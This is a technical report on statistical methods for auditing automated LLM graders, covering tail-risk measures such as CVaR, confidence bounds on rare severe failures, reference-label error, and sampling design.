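# Tail-risk bounds for auditing automated graders of AI outputs

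## What an audit of an automated grader measures

An automated grader is a language model that scores another model's outputs or marks them pass or fail. Engineers also call it an LLM judge or an automated evaluator. Expert reading is slow and expensive, so few companies could pay experts to read a million chatbot replies a month, but a company can run a grader over all of them. To audit a grader, an auditor compares a limited number of its verdicts with expert verdicts and infers how badly it may be failing on the outputs no expert saw.

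Benchmark builders use graders to mark open-ended answers that have no answer key. Safety teams use them to decide whether a reply to a dangerous request broke the rules. In training, developers use the grader's score as a reward, so the model learns to produce whatever the grader rates highly. A wrong verdict can distort a benchmark ranking, hide a dangerous reply, or reinforce bad behavior in training.

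The reference label is the verdict that the audit treats as correct. It usually comes from human experts, who also make mistakes. When the grader passes an output whose reference label is a fail, the error is called a false pass, and the reverse is called a false fail.

Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The designers of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, made this choice openly. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark sends chatbots prompts that try to draw out dangerous or illegal replies in 12 hazard categories. A group of specialised language models then classes each reply as violating or nonviolating, and people check a small percentage. Most of the chatbots under test have had safety training and seldom misbehave, so the grader has to catch rare violations. The designers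 therefore built it to minimise what they call the false-safe rate, which is how often it classes a violating reply as nonviolating. This resulted in a high false-unsafe rate. Ghosh and colleagues think the grader probably reports more violations than there are, and grader error is the largest source of error they have seen in the scores.

This bias has fairly little effect on most AILuminate grades, because they compare each chatbot with reference systems that the same grader judged with the same bias. The top grade, "Excellent", instead requires that the grader class at most 0.1 per cent of a chatbot's replies as violating. If the grader wrongly flagged more than 1 in 1,000 acceptable replies, even a flawless chatbot would miss the top grade.

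### Two graders with the same agreement rate

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a grader over 1,000,000 outputs a month, and 1 in 100 of them, or 10,000, violate the company's policy. The auditor has the budget for expert labels on 10,000 outputs, which form the audit sample. If the auditor picks them at random, about 100 will be violations. The auditor also assigns every output a loss, a number that measures how bad the grader's error on it is. In this example, the loss is 0 when the grader is right and never more than 1.

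Suppose the company can choose between two graders, A and B. Each agrees with the reference label on 98 per cent of outputs, so each makes 20,000 errors a month. All of A's errors are false fails on harmless replies, which briefly delay the user, and the auditor assigns each a loss of 0.05. B makes 18,000 errors of that kind. Its other 2,000 are false passes on replies that give real help with a serious crime, and each of those has a loss of 1. The two graders have the same agreement rate, although B passes one violation in five and A passes none.

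B's false pass rate also depends on the denominator. Its false passes are 20 per cent of violations, which is the false-safe rate as AILuminate defines it, but only 0.2 per cent of all outputs. If an auditor quotes "the false pass rate" without giving the denominator, readers can't tell which figure is meant, and the two differ by a factor of 100.

Average loss is a better measure than agreement. It is 0.001 for A and 0.0029 for B. But an average cannot distinguish a little harm on every output from a lot of harm on a few. Another grader, C, that gives scores between 0 and 1 and is off by 0.0029 on every output would have the same average loss as B, though hardly anyone would worry about C.

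### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Finance has two standard measures for this. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that at most a fraction β of cases exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall or tail value at risk, is the average loss over the worst fraction β of cases. The company in the example sets β, the tail fraction, at 0.05, so its CVaR is the average loss over the 50,000 outputs each month on which the grader did worst. No group of 50,000 or more outputs from that month can have a higher average loss.

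One formula gives the CVaR without first finding the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced it:

CVaR = min over w of { w + E[(L − w)+] / β }

L is the loss on a randomly chosen output, E is the average over outputs, and w is a trial threshold. The term (L − w)+ is the amount by which the loss exceeds w, or zero if it does not. Raising w by a small step increases the first term by that step and reduces the second by the step times the share of losses above w, divided by β. The sum therefore falls as long as more than a fraction β of losses lie above w, and it stops falling at the VaR. At that point the first term is the VaR, and the second is the average amount by which losses in the worst fraction β of outputs exceed it.

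The original proof assumed a loss that varies smoothly, with no single value shared by many cases. Audit losses violate this assumption because most outputs have a loss of exactly 0. Auditors therefore need the more general version. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) proved that the formula holds for any loss with a finite average. Both papers index the measure by the confidence level, 0.95, whereas this report uses β = 0.05, which is one minus that level.

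This example uses 20 equally likely losses: ten of 0, four of 0.1, three of 0.2, and one each of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Their average is 0.145. The table gives the expression inside the braces for several thresholds, at β = 0.05 and at β = 0.125.

| Threshold w | Average excess over w | Value at β = 0.05 | Value at β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.145 | 2.90 | 1.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.065 | 1.50 | 0.72 |
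| 0.4 | 0.035 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.015 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At β = 0.05 the tail is one loss out of 20, and the minimum is 0.9, the largest loss on the list. Every threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 gives this minimum, and the lowest, 0.6, is the VaR. At β = 0.125 the tail is two and a half losses, so the formula counts 0.9 and 0.6 in full and half of 0.4, which gives (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 2.5 = 0.68. Averaging every loss at or above the VaR of 0.4 would give 0.63, and averaging only the losses above it would give 0.75. *Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR)*, a set of lecture slides by Uryasev, also counts part of a loss in an example with six losses and a tail fraction of 5/12, where the two largest count in full and the third counts half.

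The list also shows why an auditor would not rely on the VaR alone. If the 0.9 were 0.65, the VaR at β = 0.05 would still be 0.6, but the CVaR would fall from 0.9 to 0.65. Rockafellar and Uryasev call this insensitivity to values past the threshold a very serious shortcoming. The VaR can also jump when β barely changes. On this list it is 0.4 at β = 0.1 and 0.6 at β = 0.0999, while the CVaR is 0.750 at both, to three decimal places. An auditor has no good reason to prefer one of these values of β to the other, so a measure that differs this much between them is awkward to report.

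### When CVaR adds nothing

Many audits record only whether the grader failed. The loss is then 0 or 1, and a single number p, the failure rate, describes it completely. If p is at most β, the worst fraction β of cases contains every failure and some correct verdicts besides, and the average over it is p/β. If p is greater than β, the tail consists entirely of failures and the average is 1. So

CVaR = min(1, p/β).

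With 0/1 losses, CVaR is the failure rate p divided by β, capped at 1. If β = 0.05, CVaR is 20 times p until p reaches 5 per cent, and above that it stays at 1 however much worse the grader gets. CVaR can also make a bad grader look better than it is. In the company's case, only 1 per cent of outputs break the policy, so if the auditor counts only false passes, p is at most 0.01 and CVaR is at most 0.2 on a scale that runs to 1, even for a grader that passes every output. An auditor with 0/1 losses should report the failure rate and leave CVaR out.

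CVaR adds information only when errors differ in severity. Even then, it can rank two graders differently from average loss only if at least one of them has some loss on more than a fraction β of outputs. Graders that give scores on a scale often meet this second condition, but pass/fail graders with high agreement often don't. Graders A and B, for example, each err on 2 per cent of outputs. The worst 5 per cent of B's outputs therefore contains all 20,000 of its errors and 30,000 correct verdicts. Its VaR is 0, and its CVaR is its average loss divided by β, or 0.0029 / 0.05 = 0.058. A's CVaR, calculated the same way, is 0.02, so CVaR ranks the two graders in the same order as average loss. CVaR is more useful for comparing B with C, which has a small loss on every output and a CVaR of only 0.0029, a twentieth of B's.

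With a smaller β, the CVaR would better reflect B's severe errors. At β = 0.002, the tail is 2,000 outputs, and the CVaR is 1 for B and 0.05 for A. But only about 20 of the auditor's 10,000 labels would fall in that tail, compared with about 500 at β = 0.05, and 20 labels provide little evidence for estimating an average.

### From a sample to a bound

The figures so far use the grader's loss on every output, but an auditor knows the loss only on a sample. A random sample of 10,000 outputs should contain about 20 of B's 2,000 severe false passes, but one sample might contain 13 and another 27. An auditor who just reports the sample rate will understate the true rate roughly half the time.

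An upper confidence bound is a number that the auditor computes from the sample by a fixed rule, chosen so that the number falls below the true value with probability at most δ, the error probability. The company sets δ = 0.05. If the auditor drew a fresh sample every month for many years, the bound would be too low in at most about one month in twenty. The 5 per cent applies to the rule over repeated samples, since any one month's bound is either too low or not.

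In the example β and δ are both 0.05, but they are unrelated. β determines which outputs' losses go into the average, and δ limits how often chance in the sampling may mislead the auditor. Lowering β can also weaken a bound far more than lowering δ. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (Pariente and Indelman, 2025) gives an upper bound on CVaR that allows for a sampling margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of labels. For 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.012. Lowering δ to 0.01 raises it only to about 0.015. Lowering β to 0.01 instead makes the tail fraction smaller than the margin, and the bound is then just the maximum loss, 1, which the auditor already knew without labelling anything.

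The guarantee also depends on how the auditor chose the sample. Pariente and Indelman's result, like most such results, assumes independent draws from one distribution. For the company, this means picking each output at random from the whole month's million, with equal chances and no pick affecting another. (Never picking the same output twice breaks independence slightly, but the effect is negligible when the sample is 1 per cent of the month's outputs.) An auditor who instead takes 10,000 replies from 100 long conversations gets less information from the same number of labels, since replies in one conversation tend to go wrong together. In the worst case, the grader is equally right or equally wrong throughout each conversation, and the sample gives only as much information as 100 independent labels. The margin is then 0.12, more than twice β, and the bound is again useless. A sample of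 outputs that users complained about may be an excellent way to find failures, but it cannot give a bound on the month as a whole for any choice of δ.

### The tail of the errors and the tail of the scores

Researchers also use CVaR to rank language models by how bad their worst outputs are, which is easy to confuse with using it to audit a grader. In an early example, *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) took 5,000 samples from a dataset of instructions, scored each model's outputs on eight automatic metrics and combined the eight into one number per output, with higher numbers better. It then compared the models' averages over their lowest-scoring outputs, at every tail fraction at once. Flan-T5, an open model from Google, came out close to last, though it had placed sixth on mean win rate, a common benchmark ranking based on how often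 a model beats the others.

That result is a good reason to look at tails, but it concerns the tail of the model's scores, and the method takes those scores as given. An audit of a grader looks at the tail of the grader's loss, which depends on the gap between the grader's verdict and the reference label. The two tails can move in opposite directions. If a model writes many terrible replies and the grader correctly fails them all, the score tail looks bad but the replies add nothing to the grader's loss. If the grader instead passes the model's worst replies, the score tail looks good because of the grader's errors. A ranking by score would count B's 2,000 severe false passes as good replies.

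Nitsure and colleagues tested their scoring by comparing the rankings from their merged metrics with rankings from ChatGPT's scores, which they used as a stand-in for human judgement. The two largely agreed. Because the test compares only two automated methods, it would miss any kind of bad reply that both overrate. Auditors need reference labels to find such replies.

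## Defining the loss, the reference labels and the sample

An upper confidence bound holds for one loss, one kind of reference label and one population of outputs, and the auditor has to choose all three before buying any labels. Suppose the auditor instead tries five severity scales on the finished data and reports the lowest bound. Each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 25 per cent.

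### Scoring the loss

The auditor first decides which errors count. A company that worries only about dangerous replies reaching users might count false passes and ignore false fails. The auditor also needs a rule for outputs without a clear verdict, because graders sometimes return text that no program can read as a pass or a fail, and experts sometimes can't decide. If the auditor drops these outputs, the bound covers only the easy ones. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warns in its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests that discarding equivocal results will probably bias the estimates. It suggests, as one option, calculating the figures twice, counting the equivocal results once as positive and once as negative. In a grader audit, the cautious choice is to give an unreadable verdict the loss it would have if it were wrong.

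*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 language models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist labelled all 865 answer options before any model ran, so the severity of an error could not depend on which model made it. An option was "high-risk" if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement, and "unsafe" if it directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. An auditor cannot list every free-text reply in advance, but can define the severity grades before labelling starts and hide the grader's verdict from the experts who apply them.

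The auditor then has to turn the grades into numbers, and the numbers chosen can determine which grader looks worse. Suppose a minor error briefly delays a harmless reply, a moderate error withholds an urgent and legitimate answer, and a critical error lets through a reply that gives real help with a serious crime. Grader D makes 50,000 errors a month, all moderate. Grader E also makes 50,000, of which 45,000 are minor and 5,000 are critical. At β = 0.05, each grader's errors make up exactly the tail, so its CVaR is the average loss over its errors.

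| Scale | Minor | Moderate | Critical | CVaR of D | CVaR of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Steep | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.109 |

D is worse on the gentle scale and E is worse on the steep one, although both scales run from 0 to 1 and put the grades in the same order. Multiplying every loss by 100 would only multiply the CVaR by 100, but changing the gaps between grades can change which of the two is worse. One critical error is as bad as 2.5 moderate ones on the gentle scale and 20 on the steep one. No statistical method can choose these gaps, so whoever is responsible for the policy should directly decide how many moderate errors equal a critical one.

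Both scales have a maximum loss b of 1 because no error can receive a grade above critical. A bound that needs b can rely on a maximum of this kind. If the loss is in dollars, however, an auditor who enters b = $1 million is only assuming that no error costs more, and the largest loss in the sample can't confirm it. Capping every loss at $1 million makes the maximum true by definition but changes what the audit measures, because an error that costs $50 million then counts the same as one that costs $1 million. (A cap also distorts estimates of the tail's shape.)

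### Errors in the reference labels

Suppose a grader's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and experts get 1 label in 100 wrong. In 10,000 labels, the auditor should expect one real failure and about 100 disagreements in which the grader was right and the expert wrong. Subtracting the expected 100 doesn't solve the problem, because the number of label errors varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 10, ten times the expected number of real failures. The auditor is also unlikely to know the label error rate exactly, and a rate of 0.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent would lower the expected number of label errors by ten.

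More labels would reduce the chance variation but not the uncertainty about the labels themselves. With pass/fail verdicts, the grader and the expert disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. Let p be the grader's true failure rate, e the label error rate, and s the share of outputs on which both are wrong. The disagreement rate d is then

d = p + e − 2s, so p = d − e + 2s.

Since s can't be larger than e, p is at most d + e. The auditor can't prove a tighter bound without knowing more about how the errors overlap. Even if the grader and the experts agreed on every output, p could be as high as e, because they might be wrong on the same outputs. With a label error of 1 per cent, the audit therefore can't certify a failure rate below 1 per cent.

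Statistical methods for evaluation with graders often assume that e is zero. For example, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) models the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates but treats the expert's label as the truth. This assumption may do little harm when failures are common, but in the example above it would mean counting about 101 failures when only one is real.

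Label errors inflate CVaR too. Graders A and B from the earlier example have true CVaRs of 0.02 and 0.058. If experts mislabelled 1 per cent of outputs at random, then for each grader they would mark as violations about 9,700 harmless replies a month that the grader had correctly passed. Each of these would count as a loss of 1, raising A's measured CVaR to about 0.21 and B's to about 0.25. B's true CVaR is almost three times A's, but its measured CVaR would be less than a fifth higher.

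### How often experts disagree

An error rate of 1 per cent in the reference labels may be optimistic. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether five models' answers to clinical questions were correct. Their average agreement ranged from 80.1 to 89.1 per cent across the models. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.555 to 0.656. If two experts err independently and equally often, 89 per cent agreement implies that each is wrong about 6 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent implies about 11 per cent. Experts may find a clear policy violation easier to judge than a clinical answer, but an auditor should measure expert agreement on the company's own outputs.

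Researchers often compare a grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time on teaching cases from NEJM Healer, and the best grader, Claude, agreed with them 82 per cent of the time. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a jury of language models matched the original expert panels' scores better than second human panels did, including on safety, although the second panels re-scored only 30 cases. These results suggest that graders can stand in for an extra expert on typical cases. They can't show that a grader rarely fails badly, because the comparison's own error rate is far higher than the rate of bad failures an audit needs to detect.

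Experts can disagree even more about severity. Wind and colleagues had a second radiologist relabel every answer option from the same written rules, without seeing the original labels. The second reader marked 69.0 per cent of options as high-risk, against 33.4 per cent for the first. The two agreed on only 59.8 per cent of options, with a kappa of 0.29. The second reader confirmed 269 of the first reader's 289 high-risk labels, so most of the disagreement came from the second reader's lower threshold for calling an option high-risk. Wind and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, as the second reader was not board-certified. Collecting more labels from either kind of reader would not settle where to set the threshold. The auditor can add borderline examples to the rules and, if the readers still differ, report the bound under both thresholds.

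Occasional slips are easier to reduce. If three experts label each output and each errs independently 1 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is wrong on about 3 outputs in 10,000. But 10,000 labels then cover only 3,333 outputs, and the remaining label error is still three times the failure rate in the example. Repeated verdicts from one model are a poor substitute for independent experts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on VerifyBench, ten ratings of an item by the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

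The auditor should keep each expert's verdict as well as the final label. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of software that reads head scans, had only the radiologists' consensus and could not measure how often they disagreed, so it recalculated the software's accuracy under a range of assumed error rates for the consensus. That is a sensible fallback, but the separate verdicts would have provided some evidence for the assumed rates.

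### Adjudicating disagreements

Adjudication deals with label errors with less work, because a senior expert or a panel re-reads only the outputs on which the grader and the original expert disagree. In the example this means about 101 extra readings, and a careful panel should remove nearly all of the 100 spurious failures.

But outputs on which the grader and the expert made the same mistake never reach the panel. For instance, a reply that hides a dangerous instruction in a long technical passage might get past both the grader and a tired expert. Even if the panel is always right, the confirmed failures make up only p − s of all outputs, and the auditor still doesn't know s. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same problem with medical tests, where an imperfect reference can make a test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the test and the reference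 tend to err on the same patients.

Using other models as the reference doesn't remove shared errors. Wind and colleagues tested four groups of three models and found that, without supporting evidence, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer on an average of 5.9 per cent of questions. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for safety graders, concentrated its review on outputs where its provisional judges disagreed, and acknowledges that this can miss systematic errors the judges share.

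The FDA rejects estimating accuracy by adjudicating only the disagreements. It says it knows of no scientifically valid way to do so, and that at least some of the agreed cases also need checking against a true reference standard. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also reports that experts typically advise against the practice, and that researchers have yet to establish whether checking a sample of agreed cases removes enough of the bias.

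A random check of agreed outputs gives an upper limit on s. If the panel re-reads 500 of them and finds no shared errors, the auditor can bound the rate of shared errors among agreed outputs at about 0.6 per cent, because at that rate the panel would find none only about one time in twenty. Even re-reading all of the roughly 9,900 agreed outputs would lower the bound only to about 0.03 per cent, three times the failure rate of 1 in 10,000. These bounds assume that the panel catches errors the original expert missed, which is more likely if the panel has more time or better tools.

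The labels should also be independent of the grader. The FDA warns that a reference which incorporates the result of the test under evaluation tends to overstate agreement, so experts should not see the grader's verdict before giving their own. Anyone reusing an existing dataset should check where its labels came from. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people supplied the reference labels for only 15 of one benchmark's 54 directories, and a model tuned to match human scores supplied the rest. The paper discloses this, but someone reusing the data could easily mistake all the labels for expert ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in older datasets reappear in newer benchmarks, whose builders had treated the old labels as correct.

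### Drawing the sample

The company wants a bound on this month's 1,000,000 outputs, so those outputs are the population. Their verdicts must come from the grader the company uses, with the same instructions and pass threshold. The FDA makes the same recommendation for medical devices, and warns that leaving out difficult cases gives overly optimistic results. If the company's experts read only English, the bound applies only to outputs in English.

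Once the auditor has drawn 10,000 outputs at random, experts should label all of them, without replacing hard outputs with easier ones. The auditor should not choose which outputs to label based on the grader's verdicts.

Many evaluations instead draw prompts at random and collect several outputs for each. Like replies from one conversation, outputs from one prompt tend to go wrong together. If every prompt supplies m outputs, and the losses on any two outputs from one prompt have correlation ρ, the variance of the sample average is larger than under independent sampling by a factor of

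1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. It arises because each output's loss adds to the total its own variance and m − 1 covariances with the losses of the other outputs from its prompt, each equal to ρ times that variance. When prompts supply different numbers of outputs, the average number is a reasonable approximation for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026).

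With 10 outputs from each of 1,000 prompts and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 10,000 labels estimate the average loss about as precisely as 10,000 / 3.7, or roughly 2,700, independent labels. Labeling ten times as many outputs per prompt would raise this only to about 3,260, because the outputs from one prompt can't add more precision than 1/ρ independent outputs would. Labeling one output from each of 10,000 prompts would give 10,000 independent labels.

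Correlations this large occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 with 20 outputs per prompt, so its 2,400 outputs were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9 and the design effect about 40, which left the equivalent of 127 to 133 independent questions. This increased the margin of error on a model's accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

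An auditor who ignores clustering will report a margin of error that is too narrow. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) compared a grader with trained annotators on 3,864 items from 216 sessions and found 95.37 per cent agreement, with a margin of 0.66 points. That margin treats the items as independent, although each session supplied about 18 of them. If the correlation within sessions were 0.3, which is only a guess, the margin would be about 1.6 points.

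### Clusters when the sample contains no failures

The design effect is an approximation for variance, and it doesn't give an exact guarantee when the sample contains no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a formula for evidence from clean tests, which also holds only for approximately independent trials. With n independent labels and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at δ = 0.05 is about 3/n. Substituting 2,700 for n gives 0.11 per cent, but this isn't an exact bound because ρ alone doesn't determine how likely a clean sample is. A beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution, would treat the same sample as about 4,300 independent labels for this purpose. A sample without failures contains no information about how failures cluster, so the auditor has to get the value of ρ from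 another source.

The auditor can avoid ρ by counting prompts instead of outputs. If none of the 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produced a failure, at δ = 0.05 at most about 0.3 per cent of prompts would produce at least one failure in ten outputs. The share of outputs that fail can't exceed the share of prompts with at least one failure, so 0.3 per cent is also a bound on the failure rate of outputs drawn in this way. It is ten times the 0.03 per cent that an auditor would get by treating all 10,000 outputs as independent.

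Wind and colleagues found strong evidence that failures can concentrate on a few inputs. When the 34 models answered 200 questions without supporting evidence, each of the 15 worst questions produced high-risk errors in 52.9 to 97.1 per cent of the models. On the worst question, all 34 models were wrong and 33 of them chose a high-risk answer. The average rate over all 200 questions was 12.0 per cent, so those 15 questions, 7.5 per cent of the test, accounted for nearly half of the high-risk errors. The models were answering questions rather than grading answers, so these rates don't directly measure how often graders fail. But the pattern is a good reason not to assume that a grader's failures are spread evenly over prompts.

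If a grader's failures are concentrated in a small share of prompts, an auditor can easily miss them by taking many outputs from few prompts. Suppose the grader fails on every output from 1 prompt in 1,000 and never fails on the rest. A sample of 10 outputs from each of 1,000 prompts has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of these failures. A sample of one output from each of 10,000 prompts requires the same number of labels but has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing them all.

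## Bounding how often severe grading failures occur

Once the auditor has a random sample and trustworthy labels, the simplest certificate is a bound on a count. The auditor fixes a severity cut-off before seeing any results, counts the sampled outputs whose loss reaches it, and computes an upper confidence bound on the share of all outputs that fail this badly. Suppose the company in the running example counts every false pass with a loss of 0.2 or more as severe. In result A, none of the 10,000 labelled outputs is a severe false pass. In result B, four are, with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. (These are two possible results for one grader and have nothing to do with graders A and B above.)

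### When the sample contains no failures

If a share p of all outputs are severe failures, a random draw avoids them with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all avoid them with probability (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which this probability equals δ:

(1 − p)^n = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If the true failure rate is above the bound, the probability of a sample with no failures is below δ, so the auditor will report too low a bound with probability less than δ. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the bound is about ln(1/δ)/n. At δ = 0.05 the numerator is 2.996, which gives the "rule of three" that the failure rate is at most about 3/n after n labels with no failures. Kaur credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

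For result A, the bound is 0.0003, so the grader may have made as many as 300 severe false passes on the month's 1,000,000 outputs, even though the auditor found none.

| Failure rate | Clean labels needed to certify a lower rate (δ = 0.05) | Chance that 10,000 labels contain no failures at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 37% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 90% |

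Lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many labels. Result A is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and very weak evidence against 1 in 10,000.

Safety tests of language models are often much smaller than this. Kaur calculated that if a model gives no harmful replies on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful replies is 0.57 per cent. On StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, a model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 would still give no harmful replies in 73 per cent of runs. A small sample can be enough if the limit is loose. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, set a limit of 20 per cent for false positives in advance. It found none in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9 per cent, and it warns that this does not prove the evaluator has no false positives.

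### When the sample contains some failures

With k failures in the sample, the bound is the rate at which a sample would contain k or fewer failures with probability δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = δ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n outputs fail. This is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound after the statisticians who published it in 1934. With k = 0 it reduces to the zero-failure formula. For result B, the auditor can find it by trying higher and higher rates:

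| True rate | Chance of four or fewer failures in 10,000 labels |
|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 63% |
| 0.0006 | 29% |
| 0.0008 | 10% |
| 0.00092 | 5% |

The bound is therefore about 0.00092, more than twice the observed rate of 0.0004 and three times the bound for result A. A single failure among the labels raises the number needed to certify a rate below 1 per cent from 299 to about 470.

Many statistical packages return a two-sided 95 per cent interval by default, and the upper end of that interval is the bound for δ = 0.025. In *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how language models adapt to a user's state, people rated 360 safety cases and found 13 failures (3.61 per cent), with an exact 95 per cent interval from 1.94 to 6.10 per cent. The one-sided bound at δ = 0.05 would be about 5.7 per cent.

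Result B would have the same bound if all four losses were 1.0, because every loss above the cut-off counts as one failure, whatever its size. The bound depends heavily on the cut-off. If the company had counted only losses above 0.5, two failures would have remained and the bound would have been 0.00063.

### Why normal-approximation error bars fail

Many evaluations use the Wald interval, which treats the observed rate p̂ as normally distributed and adds and subtracts a multiple of its estimated standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). In result A, both p̂ and the standard error are 0, so the interval has no width. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) avoids Wald intervals partly because they imply certainty when no events occur. Bootstrap intervals have the same defect, because resampling data that contain no failures never produces one.

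Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated models whose true accuracy was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, nominal 95 per cent intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5 per cent of the time. They consider the approximation adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

That advice is too permissive for rare failures, because the approximation's accuracy depends more on the number of failures than on the number of labels. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, then 37 per cent of samples of 10,000 contain no failures, and the auditor would report an upper bound of zero for each of them. At a true rate of 3 in 10,000, a one-sided Wald bound intended to have δ = 0.05 is too low about 20 per cent of the time. A sample that happens to contain few failures makes both the estimate too low and the error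 bar too short. For result B, the Wald bound is 0.00073 instead of 0.00092.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. They find the exact interval too wide in practice. In the simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026), the Wald interval and the basic bootstrap were also the least accurate, and the Wilson and exact intervals both improved on them.

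The exact bound is better for an audit certificate because it keeps the error probability at or below δ for every true rate, whereas the Wilson interval does so only approximately. The one-sided Wilson bound for result A is 0.00027, and a grader with a failure rate just above that would produce a clean sample 6.7 per cent of the time. The exact bound is only slightly higher, at 0.0003.

### Failures per output and failures per violation

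The bound for result A is a share of all outputs, but a grader can make a false pass only on an output that breaks the policy. About 100 of the 10,000 labelled outputs do, so only those can be used to test whether the grader catches violations. With no severe misses among 100 violations, the bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3 per cent. With four severe misses, as in result B, the bound is 8.9 per cent.

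Both bounds for result A allow the same 300 false passes a month, but a reader who sees only "at most 0.03 per cent" could easily conclude that the grader catches nearly everything. To certify that the grader misses at most 0.1 per cent of violations, the auditor would need 2,995 labelled violations. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 300,000 labels, 30 times the budget.

The auditor should calculate the miss rate using the number of violations in the sample as the denominator. If there were 85, the bound would be 3.5 per cent. Anglin uses the same denominator. If people mark 300 of 2,000 texts as containing what the classifier is meant to detect, the sample size for the share it detects is 300. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) likewise estimates a grader's true-positive rate only from cases with positive reference labels, and its false-positive rate only from cases with negative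 ones.

Overall agreement hides the problem even more. In the company's case, a grader that passes every output agrees with the reference label 99 per cent of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) therefore examines the difference between a grader's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers. This difference is zero for a grader that passes everything.

Published results sometimes leave the denominator unclear. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of prompts is 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But the evaluators sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is relevant because users receive responses.

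### Choosing the best of several graders

Suppose the company tests 20 graders on the same 10,000 labelled outputs and picks one with no severe false passes. If all 20 had a true failure rate of 0.0003 and failed independently, each would have a 5 per cent chance of producing no severe false passes. There would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one grader did so, in which case the company would choose a grader because it was lucky.

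The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of the 20 bounds an error probability of δ/20. The chance that any of them is too low is then at most 20 × δ/20 = δ, even if the graders tend to fail on the same outputs. At δ/20 = 0.0025, the bound for result A is ln(400)/10,000, or about 0.0006, which is exactly double the uncorrected bound because 0.0025 is 0.05 squared. The bound for result B rises by about half, from 0.00092 to 0.0014.

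The correction grows slowly with the number of graders. For 1,000 of them, the bound for result A would be about 0.001. The auditor could instead choose a grader using half of the labels and certify it with the other half. This needs no correction because the second half played no part in the choice. If the 5,000 labels in the second half contain no failures, the bound is again 0.0006. At δ = 0.05 and with no failures, splitting the sample in half therefore gives a tighter bound than the correction when there are more than 20 graders, and a looser one when there are fewer.

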